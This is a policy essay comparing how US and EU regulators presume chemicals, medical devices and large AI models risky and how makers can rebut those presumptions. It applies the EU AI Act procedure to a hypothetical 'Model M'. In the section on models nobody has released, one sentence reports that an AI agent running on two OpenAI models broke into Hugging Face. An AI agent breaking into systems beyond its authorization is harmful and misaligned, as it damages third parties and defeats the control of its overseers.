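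If EPA misses its deadline, the law requires it to refund the filing fee unless the company caused the delay, but the company still can't begin production. Companies often agree to suspend the review period, since a rushed finding is more likely to be a bad one. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed reported delays, and some complained that customers had stayed with older chemicals in the meantime. GAO chose the 19 to illustrate a range of experience, so their answers don't show how common delays are across the industry.

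People close to the program disagree about what causes the delays. Representative Paul Tonko, a Democrat from New York, said in a House hearing that many occur because EPA is waiting for information from the manufacturer (Tonko (2026)). Engler blames EPA's errors and its reading of the law, and says that even well-documented notices are delayed. Freedhoff mostly blames a lack of money and staff.

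EPA's figures give each of them some support. On November 1, 2025, it had 446 full reviews open, of which 302 were with the agency, 86 were waiting for information from the company, and 58 were waiting for the company to sign an order. About a third were therefore with the companies, though a company may hold off signing because it objects to the terms. Late information also makes EPA repeat its work. In the first half of fiscal year 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments it finished were revisions of earlier ones. One reason, according to EPA, is that planned production volumes change, and a larger volume usually means larger releases.

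The evidence on whether more money produces more findings is mixed. Engler told senators that the number of findings barely changed after Congress increased the budget in fiscal year 2023. EPA made 106 findings that year and 182 the next, which fits Freedhoff's account better, but the number fell to 128 in fiscal year 2025. By then the agency was losing employees. Freedhoff reports that about a quarter of them left within a year, and that the part of the office that runs TSCA lost about 40 of its 360 staff. At the 2025 pace, clearing the 446 open cases would take about three and a half years even if companies filed no new notices.

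### Lifting a restriction

A company under a consent order can send EPA new test results and ask it to modify or revoke the order. Anyone can ask the agency to loosen or withdraw a significant new use rule in the same way. A company that only wants to do something the rule restricts can instead file a significant new use notice, which starts another 90-day review with the same five possible findings.

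EPA sometimes loosens restrictions, but its statistics don't include the requests or their results, so no reversal rate is available. The number of significant new use notices suggests that companies seldom try to get restrictions loosened. By June 2016, EPA had issued 2,321 significant new use rules after reviewing new chemicals and had received only 56 such notices. It received 104 more between then and the end of October 2025. In the first half of 2026 alone, it published 64 final rules.

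Engler attributes the low number of notices to customers avoiding restricted chemicals, because missing paperwork can bring fines of nearly $50,000 a day even if nobody was harmed. By the time a company has the data to challenge a restriction, it may have no customers left. Few companies sue either, since a lawsuit costs money and could damage relations with EPA over a product that isn't yet earning anything. The low number could also mean that the restrictions are reasonable and companies can accept them.

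### The 2026 bills

EPA's power to charge companies fees for its reviews was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Republicans in both chambers used the renewal to propose changes to the law.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) released its draft in January. The draft would change what happens when evidence is thin:

- To restrict a chemical because it may present an unreasonable risk, EPA would have to find that harm was more likely than not.
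- Missing information would no longer be enough by itself to justify an order.
- EPA could choose whether to issue an order. The current law requires one.
- If a regulator in another member country of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had approved a use, EPA would have to presume it safe unless evidence showed otherwise.

Together these would nearly reverse the presumption. A chemical with a 40% chance of causing unreasonable harm would escape restriction, as would one about which EPA knew almost nothing. Freedhoff criticized a similar standard in the Senate's draft because EPA might be unable to show that harm was likely without the data it was trying to obtain. Engler wants Congress to make EPA disregard hypothetical uses, which would fix the laundry ingredient's problem without requiring EPA to prove that harm is probable.

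The Senate committee's draft came out on February 26. It focused on new chemicals and would have extended the fees for 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Freedhoff warned that the draft could let some chemicals skip review if they were equivalent to ones on the inventory, most of which EPA had never reviewed. The draft also left unclear whether a chemical could go on sale if EPA missed its deadline, as was the default before 2016.

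Democrats responded coolly to both drafts, according to Beveridge & Diamond, and by midyear nobody had formally introduced either one. In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that the spending law President Trump signed on September 2 extended the fees only until December 11 and that Congress postponed the other changes. Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but is unlikely to change much else.

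### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in June 2007, is based on the principle of "no data, no market". A company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year until it has registered the substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The rule also covers chemicals on sale before 2007, which companies had to register in stages by 2018. TSCA, by contrast, permanently exempts older chemicals from the premarket review it requires for new ones.

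The registration dossier must contain test results, and the list grows with the quantity that the company makes or imports.

| Tonnes a year | Main health and environmental data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, screening for reproductive harm, short-term toxicity to fish |
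| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, harm to the fetus, long-term toxicity to aquatic animals |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction and fetal harm, and sometimes a cancer study |

From 10 tonnes, the company must also write a safety report that assesses the risks and explains how users should control them. Before running the expensive animal studies in the upper two bands, it must send ECHA a proposal and wait for approval.

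Under REACH, companies can fill a gap in their data with results from a similar chemical, much as EPA's reviewers do. The company has to justify the comparison, and ECHA can reject it. In the US example, government scientists chose the similar detergents and were to blame if they chose badly.

REACH is more permissive than TSCA in that no government body has to find a new substance safe before production starts. ECHA checks that a dossier is complete, and the company may start production three weeks after submitting it unless ECHA objects. Engler says that some US companies now launch new chemicals in Europe first, although they have to produce far more data there. The House draft's presumption for foreign approvals would be hard to apply to REACH, because an ordinary registration isn't an approval.

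ECHA assesses data quality only later, in compliance checks on a sample of dossiers. The law originally required it to check 5% of them, and the EU raised the target to 20% in 2019. By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked about 21% of full registrations.

In 2018 ECHA found important gaps in about three-quarters of the dossiers it checked. That share overstates the problem, because ECHA tends to pick dossiers it suspects are weak. A German government study of substances made in quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more took a broader sample, and still judged about a third of the dossiers deficient. Weak arguments by analogy with similar chemicals were a common failing.

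A failed check usually has modest consequences. ECHA sets a deadline for the missing studies, which may take years to run, and the substance stays on the market in the meantime. The "no data, no market" rule therefore strictly requires companies to file but only loosely enforces the quality of their filings. An equivalent rule for a model like M would let its developer release it after submitting a safety case, with a one-in-five chance that an official would read the argument closely.

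### Authorization for the most dangerous substances

REACH presumes high risk for the most hazardous substances. EU governments or the European Commission can nominate a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer or that persists in the environment and builds up in living things. The resulting candidate list has about 250 entries, 59 of which have moved to a second list. After a fixed date, nobody may use a substance on the second list without an authorization.

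An applicant can get an authorization in two ways. It can show that it adequately controls the risk, though this option isn't open for every substance. Otherwise it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The Commission decides after two ECHA committees, one on risk and one on economics, give their opinions. An authorization covers named uses and has a review date, typically four to 12 years away, when the holder must make its case again.

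The Commission has granted well over 90% of the uses it has decided on. Like the 100% success rate for drugs with FDA approval, this figure leaves out most of the failures, because a company with a workable alternative usually switches to it before the ban and never applies. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the Commission is lax, though one case suggests it sometimes has been.

In 2016 the Commission authorized DCC Maastricht to sell two lead chromate pigments, used in road markings and industrial paints. Sweden sued, arguing that safer pigments were available. The EU's General Court annulled the authorization in March 2019 because the Commission had granted it while still unsure whether alternatives existed. The court held that the applicant must bear the risk of that uncertainty. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2021. An authority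 that has real doubts about whether alternatives exist must therefore refuse authorization, and opponents can enforce this in court.

### Titanium dioxide

The EU classifies chemicals by hazard under a separate regulation on labeling, which requires the authorities to prove the danger. In May 2016 France proposed classifying titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint and many plastics and papers, as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 ECHA's risk committee preferred a weaker category, suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted that category for certain fine powders, and from October 2021 companies had to put cancer warnings on them.

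The key evidence was a 1995 study in which female rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide dust for two years. Lung tumors developed in 32 of 100 of them, compared with one of 217 rats that breathed clean air. Scientists disagreed about what this implied for people. Macrophages, the cells that normally clear dust out of the lungs, stop working if dust fills too much of their volume, and almost any insoluble dust can then cause inflammation and tumors in rats. The committee therefore had to work out how full the rats' macrophages had been.

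The committee calculated the volume of dust in the lungs from its mass, using the density of solid titanium dioxide particles. But fine particles form clumps that contain empty space. If half of each clump is empty, the same mass of dust takes up twice the volume. The committee had therefore underestimated how overloaded the lungs were, and its reason for trusting the study no longer held.

Several pigment and coating companies challenged the classification, and the General Court annulled it in November 2022. Besides the density error, the court found that the committee had misapplied the legal test, which requires a substance to have an intrinsic capacity to cause cancer. The committee had attributed the tumors to the amount of dust in the lungs.

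France and the Commission appealed. On August 1, 2025, more than nine years after France's proposal, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It thought the General Court had gone too far in reviewing some of the science, but agreed that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant facts when it calculated the overload. The classification had stayed in force during the appeal, so companies had to comply with it for almost four years because of a mistake about density. The courts did not decide whether the powder causes cancer, and an EU government could propose the same classification again with a corrected calculation, much as DEA rewrote its reasons and put MDMA back in Schedule I.

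## Medical devices: automatic top class and requests to lower it

US law automatically puts a medical device with no equivalent on the market into the highest of three risk classes, even if it is plainly harmless, and its maker has to persuade FDA to move it down. By contrast, European regulators had to make a case against titanium dioxide before companies had to put warnings on it.

### Why new devices start at the top

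Congress set up the three classes in 1976, after an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women.

| Class | Examples | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages, tongue depressors | Follow "general controls", such as registering with FDA, labeling the device honestly and reporting injuries |
| II | Powered wheelchairs, pregnancy tests | Also meet "special controls" written for that type of device, and usually show FDA before sale that it is equivalent to an older device |
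| III | Pacemakers, heart valves | Win full approval for the individual product, usually with clinical trials |

A device introduced after the 1976 law starts in Class III unless it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a legally marketed device that doesn't need full approval. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker claims equivalence in a filing called a 510(k).

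Novelty therefore puts a device in the top class, though it is a poor measure of danger. For years a simple device with no predicate faced the same approval process as an artificial heart. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Process* (2021), Congress created a way to request a lower class in 1997, to save the agency and companies from spending money on full approval when simpler controls would be enough. At first a company could make this request, which FDA calls a De Novo request, only after filing an equivalence claim and having FDA reject it. Since July 2012 companies have been able to ask directly, as FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries* explains.

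### What the maker has to show

IDx, a company in Iowa, developed IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. No device on the market did that, so IDx-DR had no predicate and was in Class III by default.

According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a company proposes Class I or II and explains why that class's controls would give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The request includes laboratory and software tests, clinical data where relevant, and a comparison of probable benefits with probable risks. FDA does its own check that no equivalent device exists, and recommends that companies ask for feedback on their plans before applying.

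In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* on IDx's trial with 900 diabetes patients at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 patients with analyzable results, the software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, against targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. Missing 13% of cases would be a poor result for a specialist's examination, but many people with diabetes skip the recommended eye exams, and without the software they would probably not have been tested.

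FDA granted the request in April 2018, about three months after IDx filed it, and put the software in Class II. The special controls it wrote for this type of device deal with specific risks:

| Risk | Main controls |
|---|---|
| The software misses disease or flags healthy eyes | Clinical data on accuracy, plus software testing and an analysis of hazards |
| Staff take photographs that are too poor to read | Training for operators, and tests of whether ordinary users can work the device |
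| An update changes how well the software performs | A protocol describing which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Doctors misunderstand what a result means | Labeling that explains the device's limits |

Special controls serve many of the same purposes as full approval. Under full approval, FDA judges each product separately and the maker needs permission for significant changes. Special controls apply to every device of the type, and a maker can read them before it designs its trial. They also give FDA a middle option between leaving a device in the top class and releasing it with almost no conditions.

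The company bears the burden of proof. FDA declines a request if the controls would not be enough, if the probable benefits don't outweigh the probable risks, or if there isn't enough data to judge. The device then stays in Class III and the company may not sell it. The company can seek full approval or collect more evidence and apply again.

### How long it takes and how often it works

FDA first checks that a request is complete, which should take no more than 15 days. If reviewers find problems they can't settle informally, they send the company a letter and put the request on hold. The company then has 180 days, with no extensions, to answer every question, or FDA deletes the request. The statute gives FDA 120 days to decide, but the agency aims for 150 days, excluding time on hold. It negotiated that goal with the device industry, whose fees help pay for reviews.

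These are FDA's figures for its device center as of December 31, 2025. Each column covers the requests received in one fiscal year, which starts in October.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 96 | 78 | 68 |
| Accepted for review | 83 | 72 | 62 |
| Granted | 37 | 29 | 15 |
| Declined | 18 | 18 | 3 |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Deleted | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Still pending | 0 | 0 | 36 |
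| Share of decisions within 150 FDA days (target 70%) | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| Average total days, including time on hold | 270 | 248 | 250 |

In 2023 and 2024 combined, FDA granted 66 of the 102 requests it decided (65%). Those 66 were 43% of the 155 requests it accepted for review and 38% of the 174 it received. The 43% figure is probably the best guide for a new applicant, because companies often withdraw when they expect to lose. It still understates the chance that a device eventually gets a lower class, because companies can apply again and the figures don't link repeat requests.

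The deadlines seem to influence how long FDA and applicants take. For the 2023 requests, FDA made more than half of its decisions between day 148 and day 150 of its clock. Many applicants used nearly all of their 180 days. The 2024 requests took 248 days on average, split almost evenly between FDA and the applicants.

FDA has kept meeting its target despite losing staff. MedTech Dive cites a ProPublica report that the device center had lost about 22% of its workforce by August 2025. Only one of the 36 requests still pending at the end of that year had passed the 150-day goal. Under the current fee agreement, the target could rise to 90% for fiscal year 2027 (FDA, *Performance Report to Congress*). Industry groups still want a more efficient process. *MDUFA VI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they asked for changes to De Novo reviews in negotiations over the next agreement, which would start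 in fiscal year 2028.

### What followers gain

When FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a classification for that type of device, and the device becomes a predicate. Eyenuk, a California company, used IDx-DR as the predicate for its own retinal software, EyeArt, which FDA cleared in 2020. Eyenuk still tested EyeArt on more than 900 people, because the special controls required clinical data. But it did not have to establish that software of this kind could be safe enough for Class II, or risk FDA disagreeing. The standard fee is also lower for an equivalence filing, at 4.5% of the fee for full approval, compared with 30% for a De Novo request.

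Each class covers only certain devices. In 2023 FDA lowered the classification of Viz HCM, software that looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. According to Blankenship (2026), *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, the new class covers software that uses non-invasive measurements from routine care to flag one possible heart condition for follow-up. It does not cover software that detects irregular heart rhythms or gives a diagnosis. A company with such software would need another predicate or its own De Novo request.

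The restriction to flagging makes sense because hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is rare, affecting about one person in 500. If a program caught 70% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among 10,000 people it would flag 14 who have the condition and about 100 who don't. Only about one flag in eight would be right. A flag would therefore be a useful reason to order a heart scan, but treating it as a diagnosis would be dangerous.

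FDA published the formal order for the Viz HCM class in September 2026, three years after the classification took effect. Viz.ai could sell the device in the meantime because the grant itself allowed it.

Most new devices are cleared by equivalence and never need a De Novo request. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 clearances by equivalence in 2025, against 27 De Novo grants and 41 full approvals. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, reports that FDA has authorized about 1,600 AI devices, also mostly through equivalence, with more in radiology than in any other field. FDA reviewed 455 radiology filings from fiscal year 2024 and found 411 of them (90%) equivalent, taking an average of 142 days including time on hold.

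### Where the chain has failed

An equivalence claim is only as strong as the evidence about the predicate. Many chains of predicates go back to devices that were on sale before 1976 and, like the older chemicals on the US inventory, never had a safety review.

The DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, reached the US market in 2005 without a clinical trial because it was judged equivalent to devices already sold. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the implant through 95 devices over more than five decades. Those devices included three early metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

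Recalled products can also serve as predicates. By law, a device is ineligible only if FDA took it off the market or a court found that it broke the rules, so a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily remains eligible. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a surgical mesh for incontinence, in 1999. Heneghan and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* in 2017 that 61 mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse ultimately relied on equivalence to ProteGen or one other product, and that none had clinical trial evidence when FDA cleared it. After many reports of injuries, FDA moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse to Class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it.

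This problem affects more than a few notorious products. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Kadakia and colleagues examined devices cleared by equivalence that companies had recalled between 2017 and 2021 for the most serious safety reasons. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 had cited a predicate with a recall of the same severity. Recalled devices were about six times as likely as similar unrecalled ones to have such a predicate. Some of that link may come from the type of device, since a risky design is likely to cause problems in several products. In 2023 FDA drafted advice to avoid predicates with known safety problems, but this would not change which predicates the law allows.

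Performance can also decline along a chain of devices when every comparison is sound. Suppose the first device in a class catches 90% of cases, and each new one may do up to two percentage points worse than its predecessor. The fifth successor could catch only 80% and still pass every test. The simplest fix is to set a fixed minimum in the special controls or require every later device to match the original. The same problem applies to Model M, whose maker argues that M is no more dangerous than its rival. If a regulator accepts that argument, the next developer will compare its model with M.

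De Novo grants are a better starting point for a chain of predicates than devices from before 1976, because FDA has examined evidence about the first product. Later devices in the chain can still drift from that product. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023 that more than a third of cleared AI devices had predicates that did not use AI.

### Devices and drugs compared

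Devices without a predicate and drugs in Schedule I both start in the top class, and in both systems doubt counts against the applicant. But the five marijuana petitions all failed, after a median of six years and eight months, while a De Novo request takes about eight months and FDA grants most of those it rules on.

Much of the difference comes from what the applicant has to prove. IDx had to show that known controls could manage the risks of one product with one use, and it could design a trial to test that. Marijuana petitioners had to show that a whole plant already had an accepted medical use. A company can also test a device while it is in Class III, and for a lower-risk device a hospital's ethics board can approve the trial without FDA's permission. Schedule I status makes it harder to do the research needed to reschedule a drug.

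The decision is also simpler because FDA judges the science and sets the class itself, whereas drug petitions pass between the health department and DEA. FDA can also grant a request with conditions, called special controls. The deadlines keep requests from lingering for years, though this is partly because slow applicants fail.

No study separates the effects of these features. In 2012, Congress let companies apply directly but kept the classes and the basic legal standard the same. Average total time fell from 809 days for requests filed in fiscal year 2009 to 249 days for those filed in 2013. It had already fallen to 421 days by 2011, so the new law explains at most part of the improvement. FDA's 150-day goal explains none of it, because it began in fiscal year 2018. The goal may have helped the agency recover after the average rose to 417 days for requests filed in 2021, during the pandemic.

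The single intended use would be the hardest feature to copy for frontier AI, since M can write software and answer medical questions. FDA already faces a version of this problem. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA 2026) and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

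## Laws that presume large AI models risky

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model belongs in its top class if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, regardless of the model's intended use. The developer can argue otherwise. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

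### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret those rules authoritatively. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

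The top class is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is therefore only evidence of capability, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

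According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. Developers usually know beforehand, because companies allocate computing power well in advance. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep counting, because later training by the same company adds to the total.

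A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model M, which was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 4 × 10^25. If the second company can't find out or estimate M's compute, for example because the developer keeps it secret, the limit falls to a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24, or one-twelfth as much.

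### What the developer can argue

In its notification, a developer can argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments it finds too weak.

The standard of proof is vaguer. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the guidelines add that these must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Nobody has translated that into a probability, but "manifestly" suggests that slightly stronger evidence against the presumption than for it would not be enough. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and as giving the Commission broad discretion to decide which models count as the most advanced.

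The guidelines are more specific about the evidence:

| Evidence | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results, either achieved or forecast from smaller models | Developers should include them |
| Architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, tool use, and how much text the model can handle at once | Strongly advised, as far as they bear on capability |
| How far training compute exceeds the threshold | The Commission takes it into account |
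| Safeguards, whether in place or planned | Not a ground for leaving the class |

The last row shows the biggest difference from medical devices. IDx got its eye software into Class II by showing that controls could manage the risks. An AI developer that shows the same thing stays in the top class, though its safeguards count toward meeting its duties in that class. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to keep assessing. This is sensible for a model whose users can remove the safeguards, as they often can with open weights, but less persuasive for one that stays on its developer's servers. President Biden's 2023 executive order took the same approach. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the order's definition covered dangerous models even if users received them with technical safeguards.

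A developer could also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The guidelines exclude safeguards as a reason and give no example of a valid one. If a company removed all virology research from its training data, the Commission could see this as a characteristic of the model or as a safeguard, and the outcome might depend on which view it took.

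### Model M in the EU procedure

Suppose M's maker settles its computing budget on January 10, trains M from March 1 to June 30, and plans to start selling it in the EU on September 1. The planned compute is 12 times the threshold, so the notification is due by January 24. Any rebuttal must be included with the notification, more than five months before M is finished.

The company has no test results yet, so it can offer only a forecast. It would train small versions of M, measure how scores improve with compute, and extrapolate. M is so far above the threshold that an honest forecast would probably put it near the frontier, which is a reason to keep it in the class.

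The finished tests would not help much either. The company's main argument is the comparison with its rival, but the EU presumes that both models belong in the top class. The legal test is whether M matches the most advanced models, so proof that M performs as well as a leading rival would count against the company.

The company would have a better case if the training run went badly and M ended up well behind competing models, but it would learn that only in June. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provide for a second set of arguments at that point, although the Commission could presumably agree to consider one.

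If the Commission intends to reject a company's arguments, it sends the company a draft decision, lets it respond and gives it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Meanwhile the company's duties continue, and after a rejection they date back to when the model met the condition for the class. A company that ignored them while waiting would be in breach.

If the Commission accepted its arguments, M's maker would be free of the obligations from the day it was notified. It would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially, or if it learned that its information had been seriously incomplete or misleading, and the Commission could then reverse its decision. If the Commission rejected the arguments, the maker could ask the EU's General Court to annul the rejection, as the titanium dioxide companies successfully did, but M would probably be obsolete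 before the court ruled.

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as top-class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. For these models, the Commission has to show that the model belongs in the top class. It considers seven criteria, according to *Legal Considerations*, including the number of parameters, the training data, test performance and the number of users. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can also designate that model and fine the developer.

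The developer of a model designated on those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The best new reason would often be that competitors' models have surpassed the developer's, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Even then, Article 52 provides only that the Commission "may decide" to reassess.

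This right does not extend to models that entered the class through the compute presumption. The developer of a small model that the Commission picked out can ask every six months for the model to be removed from the class, but M's developer has no equivalent right, even if M is well behind the frontier two years later. This difference will affect more companies as ordinary models pass 10^25 operations, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

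### The duties and their enforcement

M can still go on the market if it is in the top class. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* lists the duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, run adversarial tests to try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and misuse. Free and open-source models in the class also lose an exemption from some documentation rules.

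Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that doesn't follow the code must show compliance in another adequate way.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's new powers. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million.

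The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers in the top class got extra questions about their additional duties. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

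The office has limited means to check the answers. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. If the EU could not verify compute, a developer that understated it would escape the presumption without having to rebut it.

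The rules may also miss models that nobody has released. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and argues that it is therefore uncertain whether the duties covered models still in testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the duties do apply in testing, because they count a model's life from the start of its main training run and expect developers to manage risk from then on. That reading fits a model like M, which its maker intends to sell in the EU, but is harder to apply to a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

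### Whether any developer has succeeded

It is unknown whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption, so the reversal rate is also unknown. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the top class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's Article 52 page links to the guidelines but not to a list, and it is unclear whether one exists. Even with a list, outsiders could not work out the reversal rate without knowing which developers had notified the Commission and argued for an exemption.

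The Digital Markets Act, another EU law, gives some indication of how such arguments might fare. It presumes that a very large platform service is a "gatekeeper", subject to special competition rules. Its wording is nearly the same as the AI Act's in letting the company argue that it "exceptionally" is not. By the end of 2024, at least ten services had avoided the label after making such arguments, including Gmail, Bing and Apple's iMessage. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok, and the General Court upheld that decision in July 2024.

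So the Commission does sometimes grant exceptions where the law allows them only "exceptionally". But those companies could use market data about existing services, and the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to make its initial decision. An AI developer will often be arguing about a model it hasn't trained yet.

### Systems that exempt themselves

The AI Act has a second high-risk category, for AI systems with particular uses. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A recruiter's software built on M could fall into this category however M itself is classified.

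Here the maker decides whether its own product is exempt. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended law, shows that under Article 6(3) a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
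- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. If a recruiter's software only converted résumés into a standard layout, its maker could call that a narrow procedural task, but software that ranked the applicants would be high-risk.

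The maker doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, register the product, and show the file to the authorities if they ask. Because there are no applications, there is no reversal rate to calculate. An authority has to find the product before it can dispute the classification. It can then require the maker to treat the product as high-risk, and can fine the maker for misclassifying it to avoid the rules.

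The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, did not change this exemption. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it narrowed a separate route into the high-risk category, for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Features that only improve convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger people. The law also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. If M's maker sold the hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it, but if another company sold the same tool, a national authority usually would.

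The Omnibus also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, so nobody knows yet how often makers will use the exemption. The law required the Commission to publish guidelines on the exemption by February 2, 2026, but they were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reads the draft as resolving genuine doubt in favor of the high-risk label. But the makers would apply that rule themselves, and they have the most to gain from finding no doubt.

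### The United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 52. The closest measures in force are state laws that impose duties based on a compute threshold.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

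Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts the computation used in retraining as well as in the original run. M's rival, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, would therefore enter the class after slightly more than 10^25 operations of further training.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's approach, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. According to Huxiu, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers the development of models as well as their release, but the main disclosure duties in both California and Illinois begin at deployment.

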